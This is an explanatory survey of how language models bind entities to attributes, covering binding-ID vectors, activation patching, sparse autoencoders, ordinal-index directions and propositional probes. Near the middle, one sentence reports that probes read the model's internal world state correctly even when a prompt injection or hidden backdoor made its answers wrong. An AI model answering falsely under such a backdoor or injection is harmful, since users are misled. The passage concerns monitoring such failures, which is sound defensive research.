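# How language models bind entities to attributes: binding vectors, retrieval mechanisms and dense latents

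## What binding is and how it is studied inside a language model

Binding is keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity within a text. Suppose a language model reads "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." and is then asked where Bob lives. It can answer reliably only if it has bound each person to the right country. Here Alice and Bob are the entities, France and Thailand are the attributes, and the person and country in each sentence form an entity group, a set of items that belong together.

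Binding is separate from recognising the words in a text. A model that registered only the mentions of Alice, Bob, France and Thailand would hold the same information whether Alice was in France and Bob in Thailand or the reverse, so it could only guess who was where. The problem arises whenever a text contains two or more things of the same kind, as almost any story, contract or computer program does.

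The model must also store the pairing somewhere. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that stay fixed while it processes a prompt. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a version of the example in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in that of Thailand, with the question of which city Bob lives in. The weights can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, because the training data repeated it many times. But the fact that Bob lives there first appears in the prompt, and the next prompt may move him to France. The model must therefore store the pairing in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each text. Researchers study what form the pairing takes there and how the model retrieves it to answer a question.

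### From psychology to tests of language models

The binding problem is older than language models. Treisman (1998), in *Feature binding, attention and object perception*, described it in vision as the question of how people select and integrate the separate features of objects in the correct combinations. Her earlier theory, which Treisman and Gelade (1980) tested in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, held that people register colours and shapes early and in parallel, but need focused attention to join them into objects. Without it, features can recombine wrongly into "illusory conjunctions". When people searched a card for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, they scanned at about 60 milliseconds per item. When the target was any blue letter or any S, each extra item added only about 3 milliseconds to a successful search. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive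 Architecture*, raised a related question about neural networks. They argued that connectionist models (networks of simple linked units) do not assume that mental states have combinatorial structure, of the kind a sentence has when its parts can change places. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the resulting challenge as a dilemma, in which a network that cannot explain why thought is systematic is an inadequate theory of the mind, while a network that explains it by implementing a symbolic language of thought offers no alternative to one. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, had already proposed a way for a network to represent structure, the tensor product representation, which multiplies a vector for each role by a vector for its filler and adds up the products.

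Work on language models started with their behaviour. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, then up to twelve operations that put objects in, took them out or moved them, and then an unfinished sentence of the form "Box 2 contains". An answer counted as correct only if it listed every object in the box and no others. They built the task because earlier evidence of entity tracking was weaker than it had seemed. In 2021, Li and colleagues had trained a classifier to read the states of entities from a model's activations, with 75 to 76% accuracy. Kim and Schuster reanalysed one of the datasets, about beakers of coloured liquid, and 87.6% of the cases were trivial because the beaker had either kept its initial contents or ended up empty. The classifier scored 3.1% on the remaining cases.

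On the box task, GPT-3 and two sizes of Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. In the main comparison, only a version of GPT-3.5 consistently beat a strong random baseline. After seven operations on the same box, it still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. The likely reason is that its training data included computer code. In a wider comparison, every GPT-3.5 model, including one that had received no training on human feedback, had been trained on code and outperformed the GPT-3 models.

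Model size and training on code now look less decisive. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short, readable stories in which people carry objects from place to place, and found human-level accuracy in a model of 410 million parameters. In Pythia, a family of open models, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, against 79.3% for human readers on the matching forced-choice task. This test is easier than the boxes task, because a model only has to give the right location of one object a higher probability than a wrong one, which it can do without being able to list everything in a box. The human score also needs care, because readers had 40 seconds for each story and 15 seconds for the answer, whereas Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people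 go back to the text, as a transformer can.

Binding covers only which entity has which attribute before anything changes, so tracking entities through changes takes more than binding. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat binding as a prerequisite for tracking and find that models rely on it heavily. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take an activation as input, on the last token of the boxes prompt in CodeLlama-13B. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 0.3 accuracy on objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about reached nearly 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. The model apparently gathers the relevant information from earlier tokens once the question arrives, rather than keeping a running record of what each box contains.

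A score on the boxes task cannot show how a model binds entities to attributes. Kim and Schuster acknowledge that, with behavioural data alone, they could not rule out that some other ability, such as reading sentences compositionally, caused the differences between models. To find out how a model binds, researchers have to examine its activations and change them.

### Residual stream, attention and patching

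A transformer, the kind of network behind these language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each, typically thousands of numbers long. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running vector for a token is called its residual stream. At the start of the network, the residual stream at "France" encodes little more than the word. After some layers, it can also encode facts about France and traces of the words before it.

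Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. From the residual stream at each token a head computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. It compares the query at one token, $t$, with the keys at that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of the values to the residual stream at $t$:

$$a_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_{s \le t}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{out}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s$$

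Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $W_O$ is a matrix that maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. This operation is well suited to retrieving a bound item. If the question about Bob produced a query that matched a key at "Thailand", the head would copy the value stored there to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next word. The hard part is working out what the query and the key would have to share to match. The condition $s \le t$ lets information flow only forward through the text, so the token "France" can receive information about Alice, but the token "Alice" can't receive information about France. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, point out that this rules out the most obvious way of answering a question that names the second item of a clause and asks for the first.

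Activation patching, which some papers call interchange intervention, is the main tool for finding out which activations matter. Feng and Steinhardt first run the model on the target text, about Alice and Bob, and save the residual stream at every token. They then run it on a source text about other people and places, such as Carol in Japan and Dave in Peru. Next, they replace the vectors at a single token of the target run, such as "France", with those from the matching token of the source run, "Japan", and leave everything else unchanged. Finally, they ask the questions again. If the model still answers that Alice lives in Paris, the vectors at "France" played no part in the answer. If it now answers Tokyo, they carried the country that the model uses to answer. Feng and Steinhardt also freeze the later tokens of the text at their original values, because the new vectors would otherwise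 change those too and make the result harder to interpret.

A probe can show that an activation contains some piece of information, but patching can show that the model uses it, which is a stronger claim. The strength of that evidence depends on the choice of texts, because patching can distinguish two explanations of binding only if they predict different answers after the same patch. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore build their pairs of texts so that each of three explanations predicts a different word. Even then, a patch near the end of the network may only copy over an answer the model has already computed, and they needed a further experiment to rule this out for one of the three explanations.

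Patching a whole residual-stream vector replaces everything it encodes at once. A finer version replaces only the part that lies in a linear subspace, the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. If $h$ is the original vector, $h'$ the one from the source run and $P$ the projection onto the subspace, the patched vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + P\,(h' - h)$$

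The approach relies on the common hypothesis that transformers represent features as directions in activation space. Tang and colleagues search for a suitable subspace by learning a mask over the principal components of the residual stream, with a penalty for each component the mask keeps. In CodeLlama-13B, patching only the kept components had nearly the same effect as the full patch, so those components carried most of the patched information that affected the answer.

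### Sparse autoencoders

In patching, researchers begin with a guess about what an activation encodes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such guess. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a model's activations to break each one into parts that a person might interpret. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write its encoder and decoder as

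$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is an activation, $\sigma$ is a non-linear function and $f(x)$ is a list of non-negative numbers far longer than $x$ itself. Each entry of that list is a latent, and the collection of them is the dictionary; Sun and colleagues work with SAEs of 16,384 latents and more. The decoder gives each latent one fixed direction in activation space, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant. Training makes the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small while it holds the number of active latents down. Some SAEs do this with a penalty. Others, the TopK type, keep only the $k$ largest entries for each token and set the rest to zero.

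The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. For latent $i$ over $N$ tokens,

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x_t) > 0\right]$$

Sun and colleagues count a latent as dense when $\rho_i$ exceeds 0.1. A latent for a famous bridge should be far below that threshold, but trained SAEs regularly contain latents that are active on 10 to 50% of all tokens. Some of these seem to track whatever the text is about.

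### Sparse in which sense, and low-rank in which

Claims that binding is "sparse" can refer to quite different things, and a further property, low rank, often gets mixed up with them.

A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, measured by following that latent over many tokens. The number of latents active on a single token is measured by counting across the whole dictionary. The average of this number over all tokens equals the sum of the densities, but it doesn't determine the density of any one latent. For example, if a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 80 active on the average token, the average density is about 0.5%. Ten of those latents could still be active on half of all tokens, and they would account for only five of the 80 active latents on average. A TopK SAE strictly limits how many latents are active on each token, but not how often any one latent is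 active.

Both of these properties concern representation, the way an activation breaks up into parts. A circuit is the set of model components, and the connections between them, that accounts for some piece of behaviour. Its computation is sparse if it has few heads or few weights. The vectors passing through a sparse circuit can still need many latents to describe them. Conversely, a latent that fires on one token in ten thousand may depend on most of the heads in the layers below it.

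A set of activations or a weight matrix has low rank if it occupies few independent directions, regardless of how often those directions are in use. A quantity that varies along a single direction and is present on every token has rank one and is fully dense. Ten thousand latents that each fire very rarely and point in different directions are sparse, but together they can span the whole space.

In CodeLlama-13B, Tang and colleagues traced one circuit for objects that the opening description places in a box and another for objects that a later sentence puts there. Each circuit has four groups of attention heads. The two groups that tie objects to boxes earlier in the chain have hardly any heads in common across the circuits. Yet both circuits pass on the position of the correct object through functionally the same subspace, since the directions that the mask picked out for one circuit worked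 equally well for the other. Comparing only the heads would have missed this overlap. Finding the subspace also does not show whether an SAE would divide it into latents that seldom fire or a handful that are active almost everywhere.

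## Binding-ID vectors: a shared label added to an entity and its attribute

A model that reads "Alice lives in the capital city of France" could record the pairing by writing "Alice" into the activation at "France", by relying on the positions of the two words in the text, or by giving both words the same arbitrary label. Feng and Steinhardt concluded that large models mostly use a shared label, which they call a binding ID. The label marks the two words as a pair but carries no information about either one. They published this account at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, and later researchers have kept some parts of it and replaced others.

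### The four steps

The mechanism runs as follows.

1. For each entity-attribute pair, the model sets up a binding ID that does not depend on which entity or attribute is in the pair. The IDs can simply be numbers, 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second.
2. At the entity's token, the model stores the entity together with the ID.
3. At the attribute's token, it stores the attribute together with the same ID.
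4. To answer a question about an entity, it retrieves the attribute whose ID matches the entity's.

Feng and Steinhardt add the strong condition that nothing else stored at these tokens affects the answer. They express it with two binding functions. $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ is the activation of entity $e$ with ID $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ is the activation of attribute $a$ with ID $k$. For the example text, the model then needs only four activations: $\Gamma_E(\text{Alice},0)$, $\Gamma_A(\text{France},0)$, $\Gamma_E(\text{Bob},1)$ and $\Gamma_A(\text{Thailand},1)$. If the two countries exchanged IDs and nothing else changed, the model should answer that Alice lives in Bangkok.

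Here, an activation means all the residual-stream vectors at one token, across layers. For entities, it also includes the vectors at the token right after the name, because Feng and Steinhardt found binding information there too.

So far the functions $\Gamma_E$ and $\Gamma_A$ could combine content and ID in any way at all. The further hypothesis is that they add two vectors:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

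Here the content vectors $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ encode the person and the country, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the binding-ID vectors, or labels. The entity's label and the attribute's label can be different vectors. The claim is only that they form a pair the model can recognise as matching when it answers a question.

### Replacing an item and moving it

Most of the tests used a task called CAPITALS and LLaMA-30b, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta's first LLaMA family. The task's texts are like the one about Alice and Bob, and each name and country is one token long. The model must find the right country and recall its capital. Feng and Steinhardt sampled 100 texts and asked the model about every person in each.

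The binding-ID mechanism predicts that activations are factorizable, meaning that the activation at "France" contains everything the model uses about the first attribute, and likewise for the other three items. If so, patching in the activation at "Japan" from a text where Japan is Carol's country should make the model answer Tokyo when asked about Alice. After the patch, the model gave high probability to the new country's capital when asked about Alice, and its answer about Bob did not change. This result counts against the idea that the model writes the person's name into the country's activation. If it did, the patched activation would have held Carol's name, and a question about Alice would have had nothing to match.

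When the experimenters patched the first name and the first country together, the model answered questions about Carol with Carol's country, but it gave the candidates nearly equal scores when asked about Alice. The unpatched words, such as "lives" and "capital", therefore held no usable information about where Alice lived.

Position independence is the other prediction. If the model matches labels, it should not matter where in the text the labelled activations stand. Testing this requires moving an activation without changing it, and rotary position embeddings, which the LLaMA and Pythia models use, make that possible. In these models the residual stream does not contain an added position vector. Each attention head instead rotates its queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position. With $R_m$ the rotation for position $m$, $x_m$ the residual stream there, and $W_q$ and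 $W_k$ the matrices that produce queries and keys, the score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is

$$q_m^\top k_n = (R_m W_q x_m)^\top (R_n W_k x_n) = (W_q x_m)^\top R_{n-m}\,(W_k x_n)$$

The second equality holds because undoing one rotation and applying another is the same as rotating once by the difference, so only the distance between the tokens matters. To move an activation from position $n$ to position $n^*$, Feng and Steinhardt replaced $R_n$ with $R_{n^*}$ and left $x_n$ unchanged. Later tokens then attend to the activation as if it were at position $n^*$.

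One experiment moved the first name's activation towards the second name's position one token at a time, and the second name's activation back by the same amount, until the two had swapped places. It then did the same for the countries. If position alone had carried the binding, the answers would have reversed completely by the end. The log probabilities the model gave each answer hardly changed for names and drifted slightly for countries, where the country moved later in the text gained probability.

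Feng and Steinhardt interpret this drift as a bias unrelated to binding, because the later country gained probability whichever person the question was about. A plausible source is the rotary embedding, which tends to reduce attention to distant tokens. To correct for the bias in the numbers below, they subtract each attribute slot's median log probability over all texts and questions. The median-calibrated accuracy is how often the right attribute then scores highest among those in the text. The correction doesn't use the right answers, so it can't supply the binding. Chance is 0.5 with two pairs and 0.33 with three.

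Feng and Steinhardt give what they call an informal argument, for two pairs, that factorizability and position independence together nearly force the binding-ID mechanism. Suppose a text puts Alice in France and Bob in Thailand. By factorizability, if the activations for the two names are replaced with those from a text in which Bob came first and Alice second, the model should place Bob in Paris and Alice in Bangkok. By position independence, those answers should stay the same if the two names then swap positions, so that Alice is first again and Bob second. Every word is now back in its original place with its original content, yet the model should still answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. The different answer can only come from something each name picked up from the slot in which the model first read it, which is the label.

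### Extracting the labels and exchanging them

If labels are vectors that the model adds, subtraction should isolate them. Take the same country $a$ once with label $k$ and once with label 0:

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) - \Gamma_A(a,0) = f_A(a) + b_A(k) - f_A(a) - b_A(0) = b_A(k) - b_A(0)$$

The content vector cancels, and what remains is the difference vector $\Delta_A(k)$. Feng and Steinhardt estimated it from averages over 500 samples, without matching the countries one by one:

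$$\Delta_A(k) \approx \mathbb{E}_{c,c'}\left[Z_{A_k}(c) - Z_{A_0}(c')\right]$$

where $Z_{A_k}(c)$ is the activation of the attribute in pair $k$ of text $c$. Since the countries in both slots come from the same list, their average content is the same and drops out. They computed $\Delta_E(k)$ for entities in the same way.

The method yields differences and never the labels themselves. One could add any fixed vector to every $f_A$ and subtract it from every $b_A$, and all the activations would stay the same. But differences are enough to exchange two labels. The mean intervention on attributes is

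$$Z_{A_0} \to Z_{A_0} + \Delta_A(1), \qquad Z_{A_1} \to Z_{A_1} - \Delta_A(1)$$

Four-dimensional vectors show the arithmetic. Let the first two numbers hold the country and the last two the label, so that France in the first slot is $(1,0,1,0)$ and Thailand in the second is $(0,1,0,1)$. Subtracting the first from the second gives $(-1,1,-1,1)$, which mixes content with label. Now take a text with the countries reversed. Thailand in the first slot is $(0,1,1,0)$, France in the second is $(1,0,0,1)$, and second minus first is $(1,-1,-1,1)$. The average of the two differences is $(0,0,-1,1)$. The countries have cancelled and only the change of label is left. Applying the intervention to the original text gives

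$$\begin{aligned}
\text{France:}\quad & (1,0,1,0) + (0,0,-1,1) = (1,0,0,1)\\
\text{Thailand:}\quad & (0,1,0,1) - (0,0,-1,1) = (0,1,1,0)
\end{aligned}$$

The first two numbers of each vector are unchanged, so each vector still represents the same country, but France and Thailand have swapped their last two numbers. France now has the label that matches Bob, and Thailand has the one that matches Alice. In a real model, the activations have thousands of dimensions, and content and label may share coordinates, but adding them works the same way.

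Swapping the countries' labels should reverse the model's answers, and so should swapping the people's labels. Swapping both should restore the original answers, because the labels match again. The table gives LLaMA-30b's accuracy on texts with two pairs each, always scored against the pairs stated in the text. As a comparison, Feng and Steinhardt repeated the interventions with vectors of the same length pointing in random directions.

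| Vectors added | Question about | No change | Country labels exchanged | Name labels exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors | first person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Difference vectors | second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors | first person | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random vectors | second person | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An accuracy near zero is stronger evidence than 0.5 would have been, because if the intervention had merely damaged the activations, the model would have guessed and been right about half the time. Instead, it chose the other person's city almost every time. The recovery to 0.97 and 0.99 under the double intervention also fits poorly with damage, since that intervention alters more activations than either single one. The random vectors rule out that any change of that size would have the same effect.

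The model could also reason from the altered pairing. Feng and Steinhardt tested this with a harder task, ONEHOP. The question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to get from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to tan. They used the larger LLaMA-65b, which answered correctly 73% of the time for the first person and 79% for the second. Swapping one set of labels lowered accuracy to between 24 and 28%, and swapping both restored it to 71% and 77%. A model that is right about three quarters of the time would be right about a quarter of the time if it reversed its choices, so the new pairing seems to have carried through the steps from country to city and from city to colour.

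They also tried statements that tie three things together, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". In each test, the two statements shared one item, for instance Italy, and the question gave that item and a second one and asked for the third. Across all six ways of assigning the roles, accuracy was 0.03 or lower after single exchanges and 0.99 or higher after double exchanges. Because of the shared item, the model still had only two pairs to keep apart in each test.

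### Labels between and beyond the observed ones

A model might use its labels like entries in a list, in which case a vector halfway between two of them would mean nothing. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-13b, a smaller model that they chose to save computation. From texts with three pairs they estimated $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$, for entities and attributes alike, and used them as the two axes of a plane. They then took a text with two pairs and subtracted $\Delta(1)$ from the second, so that both pairs had label 0. Accuracy fell to chance. Finally they moved each pair to a point on the plane by adding

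$$h(\eta,\nu) = \eta\,\Delta(1) + \nu\,\Delta(2)$$

with its own coefficients $\eta$ and $\nu$. They held the first pair at one point and moved the second over a grid.

When the two points were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%. When they were far apart, it was consistently high, even at points with negative coefficients and points outside the triangle formed by the three labels the model had produced itself. Any two points on the plane could therefore work as labels if the model could tell them apart, which became easier with distance. Feng and Steinhardt call this region the binding subspace. Their experiment covers only a plane through three labels, so it does not determine the size of the full subspace.

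They also speculated that certain attention heads compare labels directly. Without the rotation, an attention score is a product of two residual-stream vectors with a matrix between them, $x_m^\top W_q^\top W_k\, x_n$, and such a product can measure how well two labels match. Later evidence broadly supports this idea. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports binding subspaces in the space where attention compares queries with keys, along with interventions on them.

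### Other tasks and larger models

Feng and Steinhardt wrote four more tasks to test whether the labels appear beyond the original sentences about capital cities. PARALLEL lists both people before both countries ("Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively"), so each entity no longer shares a separate clause with its attribute. FRUITS pairs people with foods. SHAPES pairs colours with shapes and asks which shape has a given colour. BIOS gives a short biography of each person, usually one sentence, and asks for the person's occupation.

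With three pairs in a text, an experiment can shift the labels in a cycle, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. This is a finer test than swapping two labels because it distinguishes a change to the people's labels from a change to the attributes' labels. If the people's labels shift, the model should match the first person with the second person's attribute. If the attributes' labels shift in the same direction, it should match the first person with the third person's attribute. On most tasks the model's answers followed the predicted shift.

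Feng and Steinhardt tested the shifts on CAPITALS across the Pythia and LLaMA families and found that they worked better in larger models. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model in both families. They took this as a counterexample to the common intuition that larger models must be harder to interpret, and speculated that large models from unrelated families may converge on the same way of representing bindings.

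The most direct evidence that labels are general comes from moving them between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt always used CAPITALS with three entity-attribute pairs as the target task. They first erased the binding by subtracting the target task's own difference vectors, then added difference vectors estimated on another task. If the tasks share a common system of labels, accuracy should recover.

| Source of the difference vectors | Accuracy on CAPITALS | Mean log probability of the right answer |
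|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS itself | 0.88 | −1.01 |
| PARALLEL | 0.87 | −1.07 |
| FRUITS | 0.80 | −1.21 |
| SHAPES | 0.71 | −1.18 |
| BIOS | 0.47 | −1.64 |
| None (zero vector) | 0.30 | −1.86 |
| Random direction | 0.31 | −2.15 |

The fair comparison is with 0.88, the accuracy the procedure achieves with the target's own vectors. Labels from PARALLEL give almost the same accuracy, though the sentences have a different structure. Labels from SHAPES, which involves no people or places, still bring accuracy to more than twice chance. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that one subspace may be dedicated to binding, whatever the task.

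### Limits of the evidence

BIOS fits this account worst. Its labels raise accuracy to 0.47, compared with 0.33 for guessing. This is probably because a biography spans many tokens and the interventions change only the first, whereas a country is a single token. In patching tests on BIOS, replacing the entity worked as predicted but replacing the attribute did not, which is consistent with this explanation. The weak transfer therefore does not show that BIOS uses different labels, but the mechanism still lacks a good test on attributes longer than a word, which are common in ordinary text.

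Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice task, which was to classify the sentiment of a film review as "Positive" or "Negative". They put the answer options before the question so that the model had to bind each letter to its option before it knew the question. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this order, so they used tulu-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

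Feng and Steinhardt compared a text that listed "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive" with one that listed "A: Negative" and then "C: Positive". According to the binding-ID mechanism, the activation at "Negative" should hold the word and the label 0 in both texts, because "Negative" comes first in each. Copying that activation from one text to the other should therefore change nothing. They copied the activations for longer and longer stretches of text, starting from the end of each line. Copying those for just the last token of the option word and the whitespace after it changed the model's answers almost completely, even though these characters are the same in both texts. The option's activation must therefore already have contained the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding: the model stores one item of the pair inside the activation of the other, and the activation at the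 letter itself has no causal role.

Since the task and the model changed together, the experiment alone doesn't show whether the multiple-choice format or the fine-tuning made the difference. The format is the better guess, because Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, found binding vectors in Tulu-2-13b, a later model that is also instruction-tuned and has 13 billion parameters, on texts about people and their countries, jobs and foods. A single model probably has more than one way to bind and uses whichever is easier for the text.

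The tests were also small, with two or three pairs per text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the question always asked for the last item of a group. Almost all the texts were templates with one fact per sentence. The models date from 2023 and have at most 65 billion parameters, so the results alone do not show that current frontier models bind this way.

Feng and Steinhardt froze the later tokens whenever they patched an earlier one, so they studied how stored labels affect the answer, but not how a model produces the labels as it reads or which components look them up.

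### What later work kept

Later work by Feng and colleagues builds on the additive split into content and label. Difference vectors can be used to swap labels, but they do not show which directions the binding subspace contains or how an entity's label relates geometrically to its attribute's label. To address this, Feng and colleagues assume that a low-rank matrix $H$ connects the two labels, so that $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$ is large only when $k = k'$.

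To find $H$ they first erase the binding in a text with two pairs. They add half the difference vector to the first pair and subtract half from the second, which moves both labels to their midpoint and leaves the model guessing. Then they push the two entities in opposite directions, $x$ and $-x$, and the two attributes in opposite directions, $y$ and $-y$. They measure $F(x,y)$, the average probability of the right answers. With no push, $F(0,0)$ is 0.5. If $x$ and $y$ match under $H$, the two pairs become distinguishable again and $F$ rises. As long as $F$ behaves like a constant plus $x^\top H y$, differentiating once with respect to $x$ and once with respect to $y$ recovers $H$:

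$$H \approx \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

The strongest directions of $H$ then estimate the binding subspace. Swapping only two activations' components in this subspace swapped the bindings. The swap also worked in texts with three entities, though the estimate came from texts with two.

Feng and colleagues used one set of probes to pick out the names, countries, jobs and foods in a text from the model's activations, and the subspace to determine which belong together. This yields statements such as "Alice lives in Laos". They trained the probes on templates and tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. The probes scored within 10% of what the model scored when asked directly. This is stronger evidence than the original tasks gave that the labels are present when a model reads ordinary prose. When a prompt injection, a hidden backdoor or gender bias led the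 model to answer wrongly, the probes' statements remained more accurate than its answers.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to study when such labels appear. Each sequence had the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in place of the words and new pairings each time, and the network had to output the attribute of the last-named entity. Li and Webb then changed the label at the question instead of at the stored pairs. They subtracted the average activation for questions about the first pair and added the average for questions about the second, using half of the entities to estimate the averages and the other half to test the change. The transformer switched to the other attribute in 100% of cases.

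The training data made a large difference. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the rate was 23%. When every token in training served only as an entity or only as an attribute, it was 44%. Li and Webb argue that varied data lead a network to learn abstract labels by making shortcuts based on particular tokens less useful. A plain stack of fully connected layers, with no attention, also reached 100%, though how it implements the mechanism is unknown. Li and Webb's transformer has the dimensions of GPT-2 small, far below the sizes at which Feng and Steinhardt saw the mechanism work reliably, so size is probably not a requirement in itself. A small model can learn labels if binding is all it has to learn, but a model trained on general text may need more capacity.

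Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) report in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that vision-language models also bind the features of objects through indices that do not depend on content. These indices are spatial, and the researchers trace the models' binding errors to failures of this system.

The fourth step, retrieval by matching labels, has needed the most revision, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models combine retrieval by position with other methods when they have many groups to keep apart. The first step has also changed. Feng and Steinhardt treated the label as an abstract mark that only has to differ from the others, but Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that much of the label encodes the order in which the text mentions the items.

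## What the label encodes: order of mention and entity-relation grids

When an experimenter swaps two labels, the model swaps its answers, which shows that it uses the labels but not what information they hold. A label could be an arbitrary mark that only has to differ from the others in the text, or it could record something, such as which pair came first. If a text puts the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H, the coffee and Box Z form the first pair, and the stone and Box M the second. A pair's place in this order of mention is its ordinal index. In a plain list like this one, arbitrary labels and labels based on order of mention can give the same result, so telling them apart requires looking at how the labels are laid out in the activations.

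### A direction for order of mention

Dai and colleagues gave Llama2-7B 1,000 texts, each with seven clauses about boxes and then the start of a sentence about one of them, such as "Box Z contains the". They saved the activation at the box's letter in that last sentence and ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most and uses no information about the order of the boxes. In the middle layers, activations of boxes with the same ordinal index were close together even though their letters differed, and the index rose steadily along the first component. The pattern was clear at layer 8 and tangled in early and late layers. Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code, showed similar patterns.

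To test whether the model uses this direction, they moved the activation of the first box along it in equal steps:

$$x^* = x + \alpha B^\top (Bx + \beta v)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $B$ projects it onto the principal directions, $v$ is the size of one step, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ scales the whole edit. If the direction encodes the ordinal index, one step should make the model output the second object as the contents of the first box, two steps the third, and so on.

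In one text, the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. With one to six steps, the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, repeating "map" where "coat" should have come. Dai and colleagues print three example texts about boxes, in which 15 of the 18 answers match the prediction and the other three name the object immediately before or after the predicted one in the text. They attribute the misses to the continuous scale. Each index occupies a range of values along the direction, so a step can end in the range it started from or skip the next one.

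The averages over 1,000 texts agree with the examples. As the number of steps grew, the score of the original object fell, while the score of each other object rose and then fell, peaking roughly where the number of steps equalled that object's index. With three steps, the fourth object was the most common answer. The same happened with five other sentence types, about people who sell, apply, move, bring or push things. Replacing the hand-picked step with the average difference between the activations of first boxes and later ones had similar effects.

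Dai and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning on code strengthens the mechanism, because the edit raised the fifth object's score by about 10 in Float-7B and about 5 in Llama2-7B. But they set $\alpha$ to 5.0 in Float-7B and 3.0 in Llama2-7B, so the edits differed in strength and the comparison is weak evidence for their claim.

### Why order of mention does not contradict position independence

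These results are compatible with the earlier finding that a model gives the same answers after an experimenter moves the labelled activations to other places in the text, because the two findings concern different variables. Token position counts every token from the start of the text, while the ordinal index counts only the entities or attributes. Inserting twenty filler tokens before the second clause moves everything after them by twenty positions, but the second box mentioned is still second in order. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, the model had already processed each name and written a label into its activation before they moved it. Moving the activation changed where later tokens found it but not its contents, so any record of the order in which the model had processed the names stayed intact.

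To check this separation, Dai and colleagues first repeated an opening clause as often as needed to put boxes with different ordinal indices at the same token position. The activations still spread out by index along the first component. They then put filler phrases of different lengths, such as "I will find out that", in front of the text. The value along the component correlated strongly with the ordinal index and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

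The third test repeated the steering with a long run of "ah, ah, ah" inserted between the first and second clauses. If the direction encoded token position, one step from the first box would land on an "ah" and the model should fail to find the second object, but steering worked much as before.

The direction does not record whether two items belong together, though. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that nothing linked the objects to the boxes (one text mentions an apple, a Box E elsewhere, and a bell and a Box F lying about), the values for objects and boxes still correlated strongly, only slightly less than in the original texts. A model apparently encodes order regardless and uses it when matching an object to a box. Distance along the direction also helped identify the matching pairs in texts with seven objects in only two, three or five boxes, where numbering the objects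 and numbering the boxes give different results.

All of these measurements come from the question at the end of the text, so they show how the model represents the box it has to look up, but not how it encodes the order in the clauses themselves.

### Reading whole propositions from the binding subspace

Feng and colleagues ranked the directions of the binding subspace by strength, using a singular value decomposition, $H = USV^\top$, of the matrix that matches entity labels to attribute labels. In Tulu-2-13b, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, the strongest 50 directions were enough to swap the bindings of any two people in a text about three.

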